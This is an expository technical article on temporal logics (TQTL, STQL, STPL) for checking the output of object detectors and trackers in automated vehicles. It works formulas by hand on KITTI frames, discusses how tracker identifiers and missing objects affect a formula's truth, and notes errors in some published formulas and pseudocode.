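# Quantifying over perceived objects and tracking their identity in spatio-temporal specifications

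## Detected objects, tracks and temporal logic

A spatio-temporal specification is a requirement, written in a formal language, about where things are and how that changes over time. Engineers use such specifications to test and supervise automated vehicles and mobile robots. A program called a monitor checks whether a live or recorded stream of data satisfies the requirement. The data often come from a perception system, the software that turns camera images and laser scans into a list of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The requirement "every pedestrian stays clear of the vehicle" then applies to all the pedestrians on that list, which grows and shrinks as people walk in and out of view.

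Some perception failures show up only over time. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) recounts that different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not settle on one class of object, so the vehicle could not predict the pedestrian's path. Scoring each image separately is a poor way to detect this kind of fault, because it appears only when successive reports are compared.

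### What a perception system reports

Separate programs usually detect and track objects. The detector takes one image at a time and outputs a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it recognises, along with a class such as "car" and a confidence between 0 and 1. The tracker then matches the new boxes against earlier ones and gives each a numerical identifier (ID), reusing the earlier ID when it finds a match. In *PerceMon*, for instance, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) fed the output of the neural network YOLO to the tracker DeepSORT, and the output of both to their monitor. A detection is one reported object in one image, a frame is one time-stamped set of detections, and a track is a sequence of detections that the tracker assigns to a single physical object.

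Hekmatnejad and colleagues call the whole sequence of frames a data-object stream, D. D(i) is the set of detections in frame i, τ(i) is the time of that frame, and OI(D(i)) is the set of identifiers in it. A function R looks up an object's attributes. For example, R(D(i), id).Class is the class of object id in frame i, and R(D(i), id).Prob is the confidence in that class. Their worked example is a run of six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They used the network SqueezeDet to detect objects and assigned the identifiers by hand. The table shows the first four frames, and its last three columns give the answers to three yes-or-no questions about each frame.

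| Frame | Time (s) | Detections (ID: class, confidence) | Any cyclist? | Any pedestrian? | Two cars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1: car, 0.88; 2: cyclist, 0.75; 3: pedestrian, 0.63; 4: pedestrian, 0.64 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1: car, 0.88; 2: cyclist, 0.57; 3: pedestrian, 0.64 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1: car, 0.89; 2: pedestrian, 0.65; 3: pedestrian, 0.64 | no | yes | no |
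| 3 | 0.12 | 1: car, 0.92; 2: cyclist, 0.59; 3: pedestrian, 0.72; 4: car, 0.58; 5: pedestrian, 0.76 | yes | yes | yes |

Here OI(D(1)) = {1, 2, 3} and R(D(1), 2).Class = cyclist. A shared identifier is the only explicit link between detections in different frames. Boxes in similar places may suggest that two detections show the same object, but that is an inference the tracker has supposedly already made.

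Some detections are wrong or redundant. In frame 0, the box of pedestrian 3 lies entirely inside the box of cyclist 2, so the detector has probably reported the rider twice. The detector labels object 2 a cyclist for two frames, a pedestrian for one, and then a cyclist again. Whether a formula over the stream is true depends only on these detections, even when they don't match what was on the road. A monitor can therefore also check human annotations in place of a detector's output, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues found inconsistent labels in a public dataset this way.

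### Always, eventually, next and until

Temporal logic extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators that refer to other frames. A formula has a truth value at every frame, and its value at frame 0 is the verdict on the whole recording. Four operators do most of the work:

- **Next** φ holds at a frame if φ holds at the following one. "Next, a cyclist" is true at frame 0 and false at frame 1, because frame 2 has no cyclist.
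- **Eventually** φ holds if φ holds now or at some later frame. "Eventually, two cars" is true at frame 0, thanks to frame 3.
- **Always** φ holds if φ holds now and at every later frame. "Always, a pedestrian" is true at frame 0, while "always, a cyclist" is false.
- φ **until** ψ holds if ψ holds now or at some later frame and φ holds at every frame from now up to that one. "A pedestrian until two cars" is true at frame 0. "A cyclist until two cars" is false, since the two cars first appear in frame 3 and the cyclist is missing from frame 2.

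The usual symbols are ○ for next, ◇ for eventually, □ for always and U for until. Next and until are enough to define the other two. ◇φ is short for "true U φ", and □φ is short for ¬◇¬φ, since φ always holds if there is no frame where it fails. The operators can also be nested. For example, □(cyclist → ○cyclist) requires every frame with a cyclist to be immediately followed by another frame with a cyclist, and it fails at frame 1.

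It would also fail at frame 3 if the recording stopped there, but for a different reason. The ordinary "next" is false at the last frame of a finite recording, whatever follows the operator. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore also use a weak "next", which does not fail just because the recording has ended.

None of these formulas refers to a particular cyclist. "Always, a cyclist" would be true even if every frame showed a different one. *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams* (2026) illustrates the difference with spatial regular expressions, a pattern language for searching video. The pattern [car][car] matches two consecutive frames that each contain some car. The pattern ∃x ← [car].xx matches only if the same car is in both, so a program evaluating it must match each car's identity across the frames.

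### Why a fixed list of signals falls short

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is the standard language for requirements on physical systems. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* defines a signal as a function that assigns to each moment a vector of n Boolean values and m real numbers. The simplest formulas name one of the Boolean values or compare one of the real variables x₁, …, xₘ with a constant, and temporal operators with time bounds combine them. One example in the paper requires a continuous signal to stay between −6 and 6. Whenever a trigger rises, the signal must also come within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and remain there for at least 300.

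This suits a machine with a known set of signals. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) uses an automatic transmission as its example, with gear, speed and engine revolutions as the signals. Every requirement on the transmission is about these three quantities, and no others are added during a drive.

The six KITTI frames contain 4, 3, 3, 5, 2 and 3 detections. To require that every detected pedestrian have a confidence above 0.6, an engineer could define two signals, p₁ and p₂, and write □(p₁ > 0.6 ∧ p₂ > 0.6). But p₂ has no value in frame 1, which has one pedestrian, and a third pedestrian would have no signal. Balakrishnan and colleagues grant that STL can handle a fixed number of objects per frame with such an encoding, but the encoding does not yield a monitor for arbitrarily many objects. The requirement "every pedestrian stays clear"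 has the same problem, with distances in place of confidences.

A partial workaround is to have a small program compute the lowest pedestrian confidence in each frame and pass that number to an STL monitor. This gives the right verdict for requirements that apply to each frame separately, although the code that prepares the data now handles "every", so the formula doesn't show it. The workaround fails for requirements that follow an object across frames. For example, comparing the minima of two frames can't check that "no pedestrian's confidence falls by more than a tenth from one frame to the next", because the two values may belong to different people. Balakrishnan and colleagues also list the inability to compare objects in different frames among the gaps in STL and the related Metric Temporal Logic.

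### From freeze variables to object quantifiers

The languages that fill these gaps descend from one with no objects in it. Timed Propositional Temporal Logic (TPTL) is the work of Alur and Henzinger, in *A Really Temporal Logic*, an article of 1994 whose first version dates from 1989. Plain temporal logic records only the order of events, and they wanted to state deadlines. Their device is the freeze quantifier, written as a variable and a dot, which stores the current time in the variable. To require that a response q follows every request p within 10 time units, one writes

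□x.(p → ◇y.(q ∧ y ≤ x + 10)).

If a request comes at time 3, x holds the value 3, and the formula requires a response at some time y no later than 13. An operator with a built-in bound, such as "eventually within 10", can express the same requirement. Freeze variables can express more because nested subformulas can still refer to the stored time. In an example from Alur and Henzinger, p is followed by q and later by r, where r must occur within 10 time units of p and q may occur at any time between them.

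In 2018, researchers at Arizona State University and the University of Southern California introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which keeps the freeze variables and adds quantifiers over objects. These quantifiers, "there is an object" and "for every object", range over the detections in the frame where they are evaluated. TQTL also has functions that return an object's class, confidence and other attributes. *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent text from Arizona State University, explains the motive for adding objects, which is that the number of objects in a video changes over time and STL has no way to track this. In TQTL, freeze variables not only measure delays but also mark the frame from which to look up an attribute, so a formula can compare an object's confidence in the current frame with its confidence in the marked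 frame.

*Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* (Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh, 2021) gives an example requirement that, at every time step, any object the detector classifies as a cyclist with probability above 0.7 must still be classified as a cyclist, with probability above 0.6, throughout the next five frames. SqueezeDet's output on a KITTI recording violates this requirement because it contains no cyclist in frames 84 and 85. The patent reports that the data satisfy a looser version, which also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. Together, these results suggest that the detector still detected the rider but changed the label.

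*Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, a 2019 conference paper by Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, uses TQTL to compare YOLO with SqueezeDet. It presents TQTL's main advantage as not needing hand-annotated video. Without annotations, such a check can expose a detector that contradicts itself, but it may miss one that is consistently wrong.

TQTL cannot treat a bounding box as a region of space. Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL) added set operations on boxes and a way to measure their areas. In *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, Yang and Deshmukh trace STQL to Mohammad Hekmatnejad's 2021 doctoral thesis. Balakrishnan and colleagues used STQL in *PerceMon* to require that each object's box overlap the same object's box in the previous frame by more than 30 percent.

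Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) followed, as a preprint in 2022 and a journal article in 2024. It combines TQTL with S4u, an established logic of topological space, and works in three dimensions as well as two. Its spatial operators can also span several frames. For example, a single term can stand for the area that a car's box covers in all of the next three frames, and a formula can require that this area not be empty. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also wanted to require that every three-dimensional box contain at least one laser point, a sanity check that TQTL cannot express.

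Object quantifiers have since spread beyond this family, but they do not always cover the same values. In *Reelay* (2026), a general monitoring tool, "for every" covers all the text values that have appeared so far in the stream, including identifiers. In STPL, it covers only the identifiers in the current frame. Reelay's quantifier therefore still covers a pedestrian who walked out of view ten seconds ago, while STPL's does not.

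### The assumption of unique identifiers

All of this depends on the tracker. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that it "uniquely assigns identifiers to classified objects" throughout the stream, so no two objects share an identifier and no object's identifier changes. They write that relaxing this assumption would require adding probabilistic reasoning to the framework, which they consider "out of the scope of this work". The TQTL patent also requires unique, constant identifiers and describes this as a "necessary assumption" for temporal reasoning about specific objects.

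For their worked examples, Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that separate modules detect, track and classify objects, that the detector always detects objects, and that each detected and tracked object has a unique identifier. They say these assumptions keep the formulas short and can be dropped if longer formulas are acceptable. They also note that a formula about the relative positions of objects could catch some misidentifications.

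The paper's own data break the rule that an identifier stays with one object. According to a note on the six KITTI frames, some objects are not tracked correctly, and the box coordinates show where. In frame 0, a pedestrian on the right of the image, with the left edge of the box at pixel 861, has identifier 4. In frame 1, a pedestrian at pixel 877, almost certainly the same person, has identifier 3, which in frame 0 belonged to a detection at pixel 522. Following "object 3" from frame 0 to frame 1 therefore leads to a different object, about a third of the image width away.

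Hekmatnejad and colleagues remark that the assumption is "only needed for some certain types of requirements". One of their examples requires all objects to remain within a given rectangle of the image, and shuffling the identifiers doesn't change the result. Another requires an object, once it has a class, to keep that class until it disappears. In that case, a wrong identifier can make the formula compare a car with a pedestrian.

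## How a formula selects a detected object and refers to it later

An STPL formula refers to a detected object through an object variable. A quantifier always sets this variable to an identifier, which the rest of the formula uses to look up the object's class, confidence or position. Readers can easily misjudge which frame the lookup uses and what results when the object is absent. Hekmatnejad and colleagues formally define both, though some of their example formulas do not match the English requirements beside them.

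### The quantifier and its range

In the formulas below, a, b and c are object variables, and x and y are freeze variables. "There is an object" has two forms, ∃a. φ and ∃a@x. φ. At frame i, either form is true if φ is true for at least one value of a in OI(D(i)). In frame 1 of the KITTI recording, a can be 1, 2 or 3. "For every object", ∀a. φ, is short for ¬∃a. ¬φ, so φ must be true for every value of a in OI(D(i)). In a frame without detections, any "there is" formula is false and any "for every" formula is true.

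In □∀a. φ the quantifier runs again in each frame, so it covers objects that appear later, whereas in ∀a. □φ it runs only once, at the start. STPL has no special quantifier for pedestrians, so one restricts the range by writing ∀a. (C(a) = pedestrian → φ) or ∃a. (C(a) = pedestrian ∧ φ).

The smallest parts of a formula are comparisons. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Comparison | Meaning |
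|---|---|
| C(a) = car | The class of a is "car" |
| P(b) < 0.9 × P(a) | The confidence of b is less than nine tenths of that of a |
| LAT(a, LM) > 800 | The left edge of a's box lies beyond pixel 800 |
| Dist(a, CT, b, CT) < 2 | The centres of the two boxes are less than 2 units apart |
| a = b | Both variables hold the same identifier |
| τ − x ≤ 2 | At most 2 seconds have passed since the frame stored in x |
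| F − x ≤ 2 | At most 2 frames have passed since the frame stored in x |

A freeze variable stores a frame number, which a formula can use to compute the delay since that frame in either frames or seconds. If x holds 0 and the evaluation has reached frame 2 of the KITTI recording, F − x is 2 frames and τ − x is 0.08 seconds.

### Which object, and from which frame

Evaluation relies on two lookup tables, called environments. The environment ε holds the value of each variable, which is an identifier for an object variable and a frame number for a freeze variable. The environment ζ holds, for each object variable, the frame from which to read the object's data. If the formula has not fixed such a frame, the entry in ζ is ⊥, meaning "unspecified". Both environments start out empty, and three constructions fill them. At frame i, with k as the identifier on trial:

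- ∃a@x sets ε(a) = k, ε(x) = i and ζ(a) = i.
- ∃a sets ε(a) = k and ζ(a) = ⊥.
- x. φ, a freeze without a quantifier, sets ε(x) = i and leaves the object variables alone.

The lookup rule for confidence is then

P(a) = R(D(n), ε(a)).Prob, where n = ζ(a) if ζ(a) is a frame number, and n = i if ζ(a) = ⊥.

For a variable with @x, P(a) remains the confidence in the frame where the quantifier chose the object, even after the evaluation moves to other frames. Without @x, P(a) is the confidence in whichever frame the evaluation has reached. The same rule applies to classes, positions and boxes.

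One of the paper's first examples shows how easily the two get mixed up. The requirement is that some car in the current frame reach a confidence above 0.9 within 1.5 seconds. Hekmatnejad and colleagues write it with a time bound on the operator,

∃a. (C(a) = car ∧ ◇[0,1.5] P(a) > 0.9),

and then, as the same requirement in STPL's own notation, with a freeze variable:

∃a@x. (C(a) = car ∧ ◇(τ − x ≤ 1.5 ∧ P(a) > 0.9)).

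Under their definition the two formulas differ. The only car in frame 0 of the KITTI recording is object 1, with a confidence of 0.88, which rises to 0.92 in frame 3. The first formula is therefore true at frame 0. In the second, @x has set ζ(a) to 0, so P(a) stays at 0.88 in every later frame and the formula is false. The remedy is to freeze the time separately from the object:

x. ∃a. (C(a) = car ∧ ◇(τ − x ≤ 1.5 ∧ P(a) > 0.9)).

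Now x still measures the delay, but a is live.

Related logics do not always record the frame in which an object was selected. Balakrishnan and colleagues give a semantics for STQL with one environment for frozen times and frames and another for identifiers, but it does not tie an object variable to the frame where the quantifier selected it. Classes and confidences come from the current frame, and the notation for a variable's box does not mention a frame. Yet their overlap requirement compares an object's box with its box in the previous frame, so a reader has to supply a rule like STPL's to evaluate it.

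### A formula worked by hand

Suppose that no object's confidence may fall by more than a tenth from one frame to the next. In STPL:

□∀a@x. ○w ∀b. (a = b → P(b) ≥ 0.9 × P(a)).

Here ○w is the weak "next", which is true at the last frame. The formula simplifies a requirement from Hekmatnejad and colleagues that covers the next two seconds and allows a drop in confidence if the frame rate falls below 10 per second. It uses two variables for one object. The snapshot a holds the old confidence, and the live variable b gives the new one.

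To keep the work short, take only frames 0 to 2 of the KITTI recording and only objects 1 and 2. The confidences of object 1 are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.89, and those of object 2 are 0.75, 0.57 and 0.65. This is the evaluation at frame 0 for the trial a = 2:

1. At the start, ε and ζ are empty.
2. The quantifier ∀a@x tries identifier 2. Now ε = {a: 2, x: 0} and ζ = {a: 0}.
3. The operator ○w moves the evaluation to frame 1. Neither environment changes.
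4. The quantifier ∀b tries identifier 1. Now ε = {a: 2, x: 0, b: 1} and ζ = {a: 0, b: ⊥}. Since a = b is false, the implication is true.
5. The quantifier ∀b tries identifier 2. Now ε = {a: 2, x: 0, b: 2} and ζ = {a: 0, b: ⊥}. This time a = b is true, so the confidences matter. P(b) comes from frame 1 and is 0.57. P(a) comes from frame 0 and is 0.75, nine tenths of which is 0.675. The comparison 0.57 ≥ 0.675 is false, and so is the implication.

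The table lists all the trials that start at frames 0 and 1, with the environments as they stand after both quantifiers.

| Evaluation moves | ε | ζ | Comparison | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | a: 1, x: 0, b: 1 | a: 0, b: ⊥ | 0.88 ≥ 0.792 | true |
| 0 to 1 | a: 1, x: 0, b: 2 | a: 0, b: ⊥ | none, a ≠ b | true |
| 0 to 1 | a: 2, x: 0, b: 1 | a: 0, b: ⊥ | none, a ≠ b | true |
| 0 to 1 | a: 2, x: 0, b: 2 | a: 0, b: ⊥ | 0.57 ≥ 0.675 | **false** |
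| 1 to 2 | a: 1, x: 1, b: 1 | a: 1, b: ⊥ | 0.89 ≥ 0.792 | true |
| 1 to 2 | a: 1, x: 1, b: 2 | a: 1, b: ⊥ | none, a ≠ b | true |
| 1 to 2 | a: 2, x: 1, b: 1 | a: 1, b: ⊥ | none, a ≠ b | true |
| 1 to 2 | a: 2, x: 1, b: 2 | a: 1, b: ⊥ | 0.65 ≥ 0.513 | true |

At frame 2, the quantifier ∀a@x still makes two trials, with ζ(a) = 2. Because there is no frame 3, the weak "next" is true in both trials and b never receives a value. One false entry makes the "always" formula false, so the recording violates the requirement.

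Without the @x, both variables would be live. Step 5 would then compare 0.57 with nine tenths of 0.57, and the implication would be true. A confidence is never less than nine tenths of itself, so no recording could violate that formula, and a monitor would never report a problem.

### What equality compares

The comparison a = b is true exactly when ε(a) = ε(b). It compares only the two labels, without using ζ or any attribute of the objects, so it can be true when two different real objects share a label and false when one real object has two labels.

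The same label can belong to different people. One of the paper's requirements is that eventually some object shifts to the right in the next frame:

◇∃a@x. ○∃b. (a = b ∧ LAT(a, LM) < LAT(b, LM)).

If we choose a = 3 in frame 0, this formula is true because in frame 1 identifier 3 belongs to a different detection farther right. The result happens to be correct, since car 1 and cyclist 2 also move slightly to the right.

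Conversely, one person can have two identifiers. The formula ◇∃a. ∃b. (a ≠ b ∧ C(a) = C(b)) expresses that some frame has two objects of the same class. Without the condition a ≠ b, both variables could take identifier 1. But the condition guarantees only that the identifiers differ. In frame 0, cyclist 2 and pedestrian 3 satisfy a ≠ b, though they are probably the same rider.

STPL also uses equality to test whether an object is present. The formula ∃b. (a = b) is true when some object in the current frame has the identifier stored in a, and ∀b. (a ≠ b) is true when none has. Hekmatnejad and colleagues recognise new objects by applying the second test to the previous frame. They describe these objects as appearing for the first time, but the formula checks only one frame back. Identifier 4 occurs in frame 0, is missing from frames 1 and 2, and returns in frame 3, where it counts as new again.

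The choice between "and" and "implies" after an equality matters a great deal. Balakrishnan and colleagues formalise their overlap requirement as

∀a@x. ●∃b@y. (a = b → overlap),

where ● means "in the previous frame" and "overlap" stands for the 30 percent condition. Any other object in the previous frame makes a = b false and the implication true, and "there is" needs only one such object. Take a = 3 in frame 1 of the KITTI recording. The identifier's jump to a different detection is exactly the kind of fault that the requirement should expose, yet the trial b = 1 makes the formula true. Replacing "implies" by "and" would expose the jump, though it would also flag every newcomer, which has no box in the previous frame. Keeping "implies" and changing ∃b to ∀b would expose the jump and let newcomers pass.

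A variable also has to stay within the scope of its quantifier. Another of the STPL examples requires that if an object leaves the image on the right and reappears within a second, it reappears on the right. The condition of the formula contains ∃c. (b = c), which finds the returning object, but the conclusion uses LAT(c, LM) outside that quantifier's scope, where c has no value. Replacing c with b would give the object's old position, because b is a snapshot. A sound conclusion would be ○w ∀c. (b = c → LAT(c, LM) > ¾W), where W is the width of the image. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that their grammar cannot rule out such unbound variables and suggest a simple check of the formula's structure to catch them.

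### When the object is missing

A live variable may hold an identifier that no longer occurs. For example, if a = 4 in frame 0 of the KITTI recording, there is no data for evaluating P(a) in frame 1, because object 4 is absent from that frame. In STPL, a comparison of classes, confidences, distances or positions is false whenever the identifier is not in OI(D(i)), the set for the current frame. This case takes priority over all others. It doesn't apply to a = b or to the constraints on time and frames, which need no data about the object.

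A familiar equivalence no longer holds under this rule. Let d(a) be the distance in metres from the vehicle to object a. Suppose a pedestrian is 3 metres away in frame 0, 2.4 metres away in frame 1, and out of view in frame 2.

| | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d(a) ≥ 2 | true | true | false |
| d(a) < 2 | false | false | false |
| ¬(d(a) < 2) | true | true | true |

Once the pedestrian is no longer detected, "at least 2 metres" and "not below 2 metres" are different conditions, although they are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. The formula ∀a. □(d(a) ≥ 2) is false at frame 0, while ∀a. □¬(d(a) < 2) is true. Under the first formula, a pedestrian who walks out of view 20 metres away would trigger an alarm. Under the second, a pedestrian who disappears behind a van at 2.4 metres would not, however close they come while hidden. Software that simplifies formulas by rewriting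 ¬(d(a) < 2) as d(a) ≥ 2 would therefore change the requirement.

A second variable makes the choice visible:

- ∃b. (a = b ∧ d(b) ≥ 2) requires the object to be present and at least 2 metres away.
- ∀b. (a = b → d(b) ≥ 2) requires the distance only if the object is present.

Both patterns occur in the STPL paper, and a reader cannot always tell from the English wording which one a formula uses. One requirement is that if a pedestrian is detected with a confidence above 0.8, the confidence should not fall below 0.7 during the next second. Its formula follows the "there is" pattern, so a pedestrian who leaves the image within that second violates it. The requirement that the boxes of cars never grow follows the "for every" pattern, so a car that vanishes does not violate it. A car that the detector relabels as something else does not violate it either, because the condition includes the class.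 The cyclist requirement of Yang and Deshmukh needs the same choice between patterns, since a rider may disappear around a corner in the third of the five frames.

Negative free logic has a similar rule. Free logics allow names that refer to nothing, and in negative free logic every simple statement containing such a name is false. "Pegasus is white" and "Pegasus is black" are both false, and "it is not the case that Pegasus is white" is true, as in the third row of the table. To say that a thing exists, free logic says "there is something identical with it", which is also STPL's test for presence. In both logics, we can conclude that a fact about every object in the range holds for a named object only if the named object passes that test.

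STPL and negative free logic treat equality differently. In negative free logic, every simple statement with an empty name is false, including "Pegasus is Pegasus". In STPL, a = a remains true after the object has gone, because ε still holds the identifier.

STPL's rule also reaches further than an empty name would justify, because it applies to snapshots. Take the formula

∃a@x. (LAT(a, LM) > 800 ∧ ○(P(a) > 0.6)).

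In frame 0 only object 4 lies that far to the right, and its confidence is 0.64. Since a is a snapshot, the lookup rule gives P(a) = 0.64 in frame 1 as well, which is above 0.6. But object 4 is absent from frame 1, so the missing-object rule makes the comparison false despite the stored value, and the whole formula is false. This never matters in the worked formula, because a = b guarantees that the identifier is present. It does matter when comparing a lost pedestrian's last position with that of a new detection, for example to see whether the tracker has given the same person a new identifier. A Dist comparison evaluated in the later frame is false however close the two positions are.

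### Where the printed algorithm differs

The pseudocode for the STPL monitor contradicts the definition in how it handles missing objects. Algorithm 3 in the paper checks whether a snapshot's object exists in the frame where the quantifier chose it, and whether a live variable's object exists in the current frame. Under this rule, the formula about object 4 is true because object 4 exists in frame 0. This behaviour is arguably more sensible for snapshots.

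The test is also different. The pseudocode checks whether the identifier is greater than the number of objects in the frame, rather than whether it belongs to OI(D(i)). The two tests agree if the identifiers in every frame run from 1 to n without gaps, as they do in all six KITTI frames. The identifiers in those frames number the boxes from left to right, so they are closer to list positions than to track labels.

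Correct tracking can leave gaps in the identifiers. If object 1 drives away and object 2 stays, the next frame contains one object, whose identifier is 2. The pseudocode would treat object 2 as missing, because its identifier is greater than the number of objects in the frame, and object 1 as present. It also tries only identifiers up to the largest number of objects in any frame, so it would never try 57 unless some frame contained at least 57 objects. Renumbering the objects in each frame would satisfy the test but destroy the link between frames that cross-frame formulas depend on.

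None of this proves that the released software has the fault, since a program may translate identifiers before it evaluates anything. The software is public, and GitLab's *Model Checking* page lists it as a monitoring tool in C/C++. A recording of two frames would distinguish the two rules. Let frame 0 contain car 1 and pedestrian 2, let frame 1 contain only pedestrian 2 with a confidence of 0.9, and evaluate

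∃a. (C(a) = pedestrian ∧ ○(P(a) > 0.5)).

This is true under the definition but false under the pseudocode. Anyone planning to use the tool with identifiers from a real tracker can run this check first.

### Boxes as regions

STPL can also treat an object's box as a set of points. The term σ(a) stands for the box of a and follows the lookup rule for snapshots and live variables. A formula can combine boxes into other regions, such as the intersection σ(a) ⊓ σ(b) and the union σ(a) ⊔ σ(b). It can then test whether a region contains at least one point, or compare the region's area with a number or another area.

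The boxes for cyclist 2 in frames 0 and 1 overlap in a region 197 pixels wide and 258 pixels high. The area of this region is 50,826 square pixels, or about 91 percent of the box in frame 1. A formula that makes this comparison needs a snapshot for the old box and a live variable for the new one.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues use such a comparison to check that a camera's frame rate is high enough. Each car's first box must cover at least a tenth of its box in each of the next three frames. They report that the KITTI frames satisfy the formula. That is correct for cars, but the printed formula omits the condition C(a) = car and so covers every object. Under the definition, object 3 violates it because its boxes in frames 0 and 1 do not overlap.

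Two more operators combine regions over time. The term ◇ˢ σ(a), "spatial eventually", is the union of the boxes of a in the current and later frames. The term □ˢ σ(a), "spatial always", is their intersection. Both operators accept limits in seconds or frames. For car 1 in frames 0 to 3, the intersection extends from pixel 61 to 216 horizontally and from 152 to 266 vertically. Because it is not empty, the car satisfies the requirement that an object's boxes over those four frames share a point. The variable must be live here, because a snapshot would supply the same box four times and the requirement would always be satisfied.

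Depending on where "always" appears, a formula can also require that a region be non-empty in every frame or that the region's intersection over all frames be non-empty. In an example from the STPL paper, a region moves across four frames. It is non-empty in each frame, but no point belongs to it in all four, so it meets the first requirement but not the second.

The missing-object rule applies differently to boxes. For a snapshot, the definition of σ(a) takes the box from the frame of selection, whether or not the object is still present. A formula can therefore test whether a vanished car's last box overlaps a box in the next frame, even though the corresponding Dist comparison would be false. For a live variable whose object is absent, the definition specifies no region, and the pseudocode enters NaN ("not a number"). Formulas that follow a live box over several frames should therefore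 test whether the object is present.

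## What "every pedestrian stays clear" can mean

The English requirement does not specify which pedestrians it covers or how long a monitor must follow each one. In the four formalisations below, d(a) is again the distance in metres from the vehicle to object a, and ped(a) is short for C(a) = pedestrian. Similarly, near(a) is short for ∃b. (a = b ∧ d(b) < 5), which is true when a is in the current frame and less than 5 metres away.

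(1) □∀a. (ped(a) → d(a) ≥ 2)

"Every pedestrian stays clear" can mean that in every frame, every pedestrian is at least 2 metres away. New pedestrians are included as soon as the detector reports them, and the monitor doesn't need to track identities between frames.

(2) ∀a. (ped(a) → □∀b. (a = b → d(b) ≥ 2))

"Every pedestrian stays clear" can mean that every pedestrian in the first frame is at least 2 metres away whenever they appear in the recording. A child who runs into view in the second frame can then come within half a metre without violating the requirement.

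(3) □x. ∀a. ((ped(a) ∧ d(a) < 5) → ◇(τ − x ≤ 3 ∧ ∃b. (a = b ∧ d(b) > 5)))

Whenever a pedestrian is within 5 metres, that same pedestrian must be more than 5 metres away at some point in the next 3 seconds. This condition applies in every frame of a close encounter, but if the pedestrian stays in view, only the first frame needs to be checked. A pedestrian who moves more than 5 metres away by the first frame's deadline also meets the deadlines of the later frames.

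(4) □x. ∀a. (ped(a) → ¬(near(a) U (τ − x > 2 ∧ near(a))))

No pedestrian remains within 5 metres for more than 2 seconds.

The table applies the formulas to five encounters, assuming frequent frames, correct detection and correct identifiers. The pedestrian is in view from the first frame unless stated otherwise.

| Encounter | (1) | (2) | (3) | (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks beside the vehicle at 3 m for 10 s, then leaves | true | true | false | false |
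| Passes at 1 m, is within 5 m for 1.5 s, then walks on in view | false | false | true | true |
| The same, but comes into view after the first frame | false | true | true | true |
| Stands 4 m away for 2.5 s, then walks on in view | true | true | true | false |
| Stands 4 m away for 1 s, then disappears behind a van for good | true | true | false | true |

Formula (2) is easy to write by accident because it differs from (1) mainly in the order of "always" and "for every". Hekmatnejad and colleagues give formulas with both orders for a requirement that other cars keep a fixed position relative to the vehicle.

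### Why (1) does not need a tracker

In a frame-local formula, no temporal operator comes between a quantifier and the object variable it binds, so the formula uses each object only in the frame where the quantifier selected it. Formula (1) is frame-local. The other three are cross-frame because the variable *a* appears inside a temporal operator and its quantifier is outside that operator.

Take a stream D and, for each frame i, a one-to-one function πᵢ that replaces the identifiers in OI(D(i)) with others. The renamed stream D′ has the same times, classes, confidences and boxes as D. The functions for different frames can be unrelated, so one pedestrian may be 3 in one frame of D′ and 57 in the next.

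**Claim.** A frame-local requirement has the same truth value on D and on D′.

The proof needs a slightly more general statement, because a part of a formula can contain variables whose quantifiers lie outside that part. Let φ be such a part. Suppose that each of these object variables holds an identifier from frame i, and that ζ gives it either ⊥ or i. Let ε′ be the same as ε, except that πᵢ replaces the identifiers these variables hold. Then φ has the same value at frame i of D under ε as at frame i of D′ under ε′. The proof is by induction on the structure of φ:

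- **Attributes.** A comparison of classes, confidences, distances or boxes uses only frame i. The renamed identifiers lead to the same detections, so the values are the same.
- **Equality.** Since πᵢ is one-to-one, ε(a) = ε(b) exactly when πᵢ(ε(a)) = πᵢ(ε(b)).
- **Time.** Constraints such as τ − x ≤ 2 don't involve identifiers.
- **"Not" and "or".** If the parts keep their values, so does the whole.
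- **Freeze variables.** The construction x. φ stores the same frame number i in both cases.
- **Object quantifiers.** In D, ∃a tries every k in OI(D(i)). In D′ it tries every πᵢ(k). By the induction hypothesis, each trial in D has the same result as the corresponding trial in D′, so one succeeds in D exactly when one succeeds in D′.
- **Temporal operators.** Suppose φ is ○ψ, or ψ U χ, or one of the past operators. Because the formula is frame-local, ψ and χ contain no object variable from outside. Their values at another frame j therefore don't depend on what the object variables held at frame i, and the induction hypothesis applies at j with πⱼ in place of πᵢ.

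A complete requirement has no variables from outside, so at frame 0 the general statement gives the claim. ∎

The last case fails for cross-frame formulas. If a variable in frame j holds an identifier from frame i, πᵢ has renamed that identifier, while πⱼ has renamed the detections in frame j. The spatial operators ◇ˢ and □ˢ also count as temporal operators here because they follow an object's box through several frames.

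The claim explains why Hekmatnejad and colleagues don't need unique identifiers to require that all objects stay inside a rectangle. It also shows that their requirement "at least one frame has two objects of the same class" needs less than the full set of assumptions they list for it, which includes unique identifiers. The formula is frame-local, so objects in the same frame need different identifiers, but identifiers don't have to be linked between frames.

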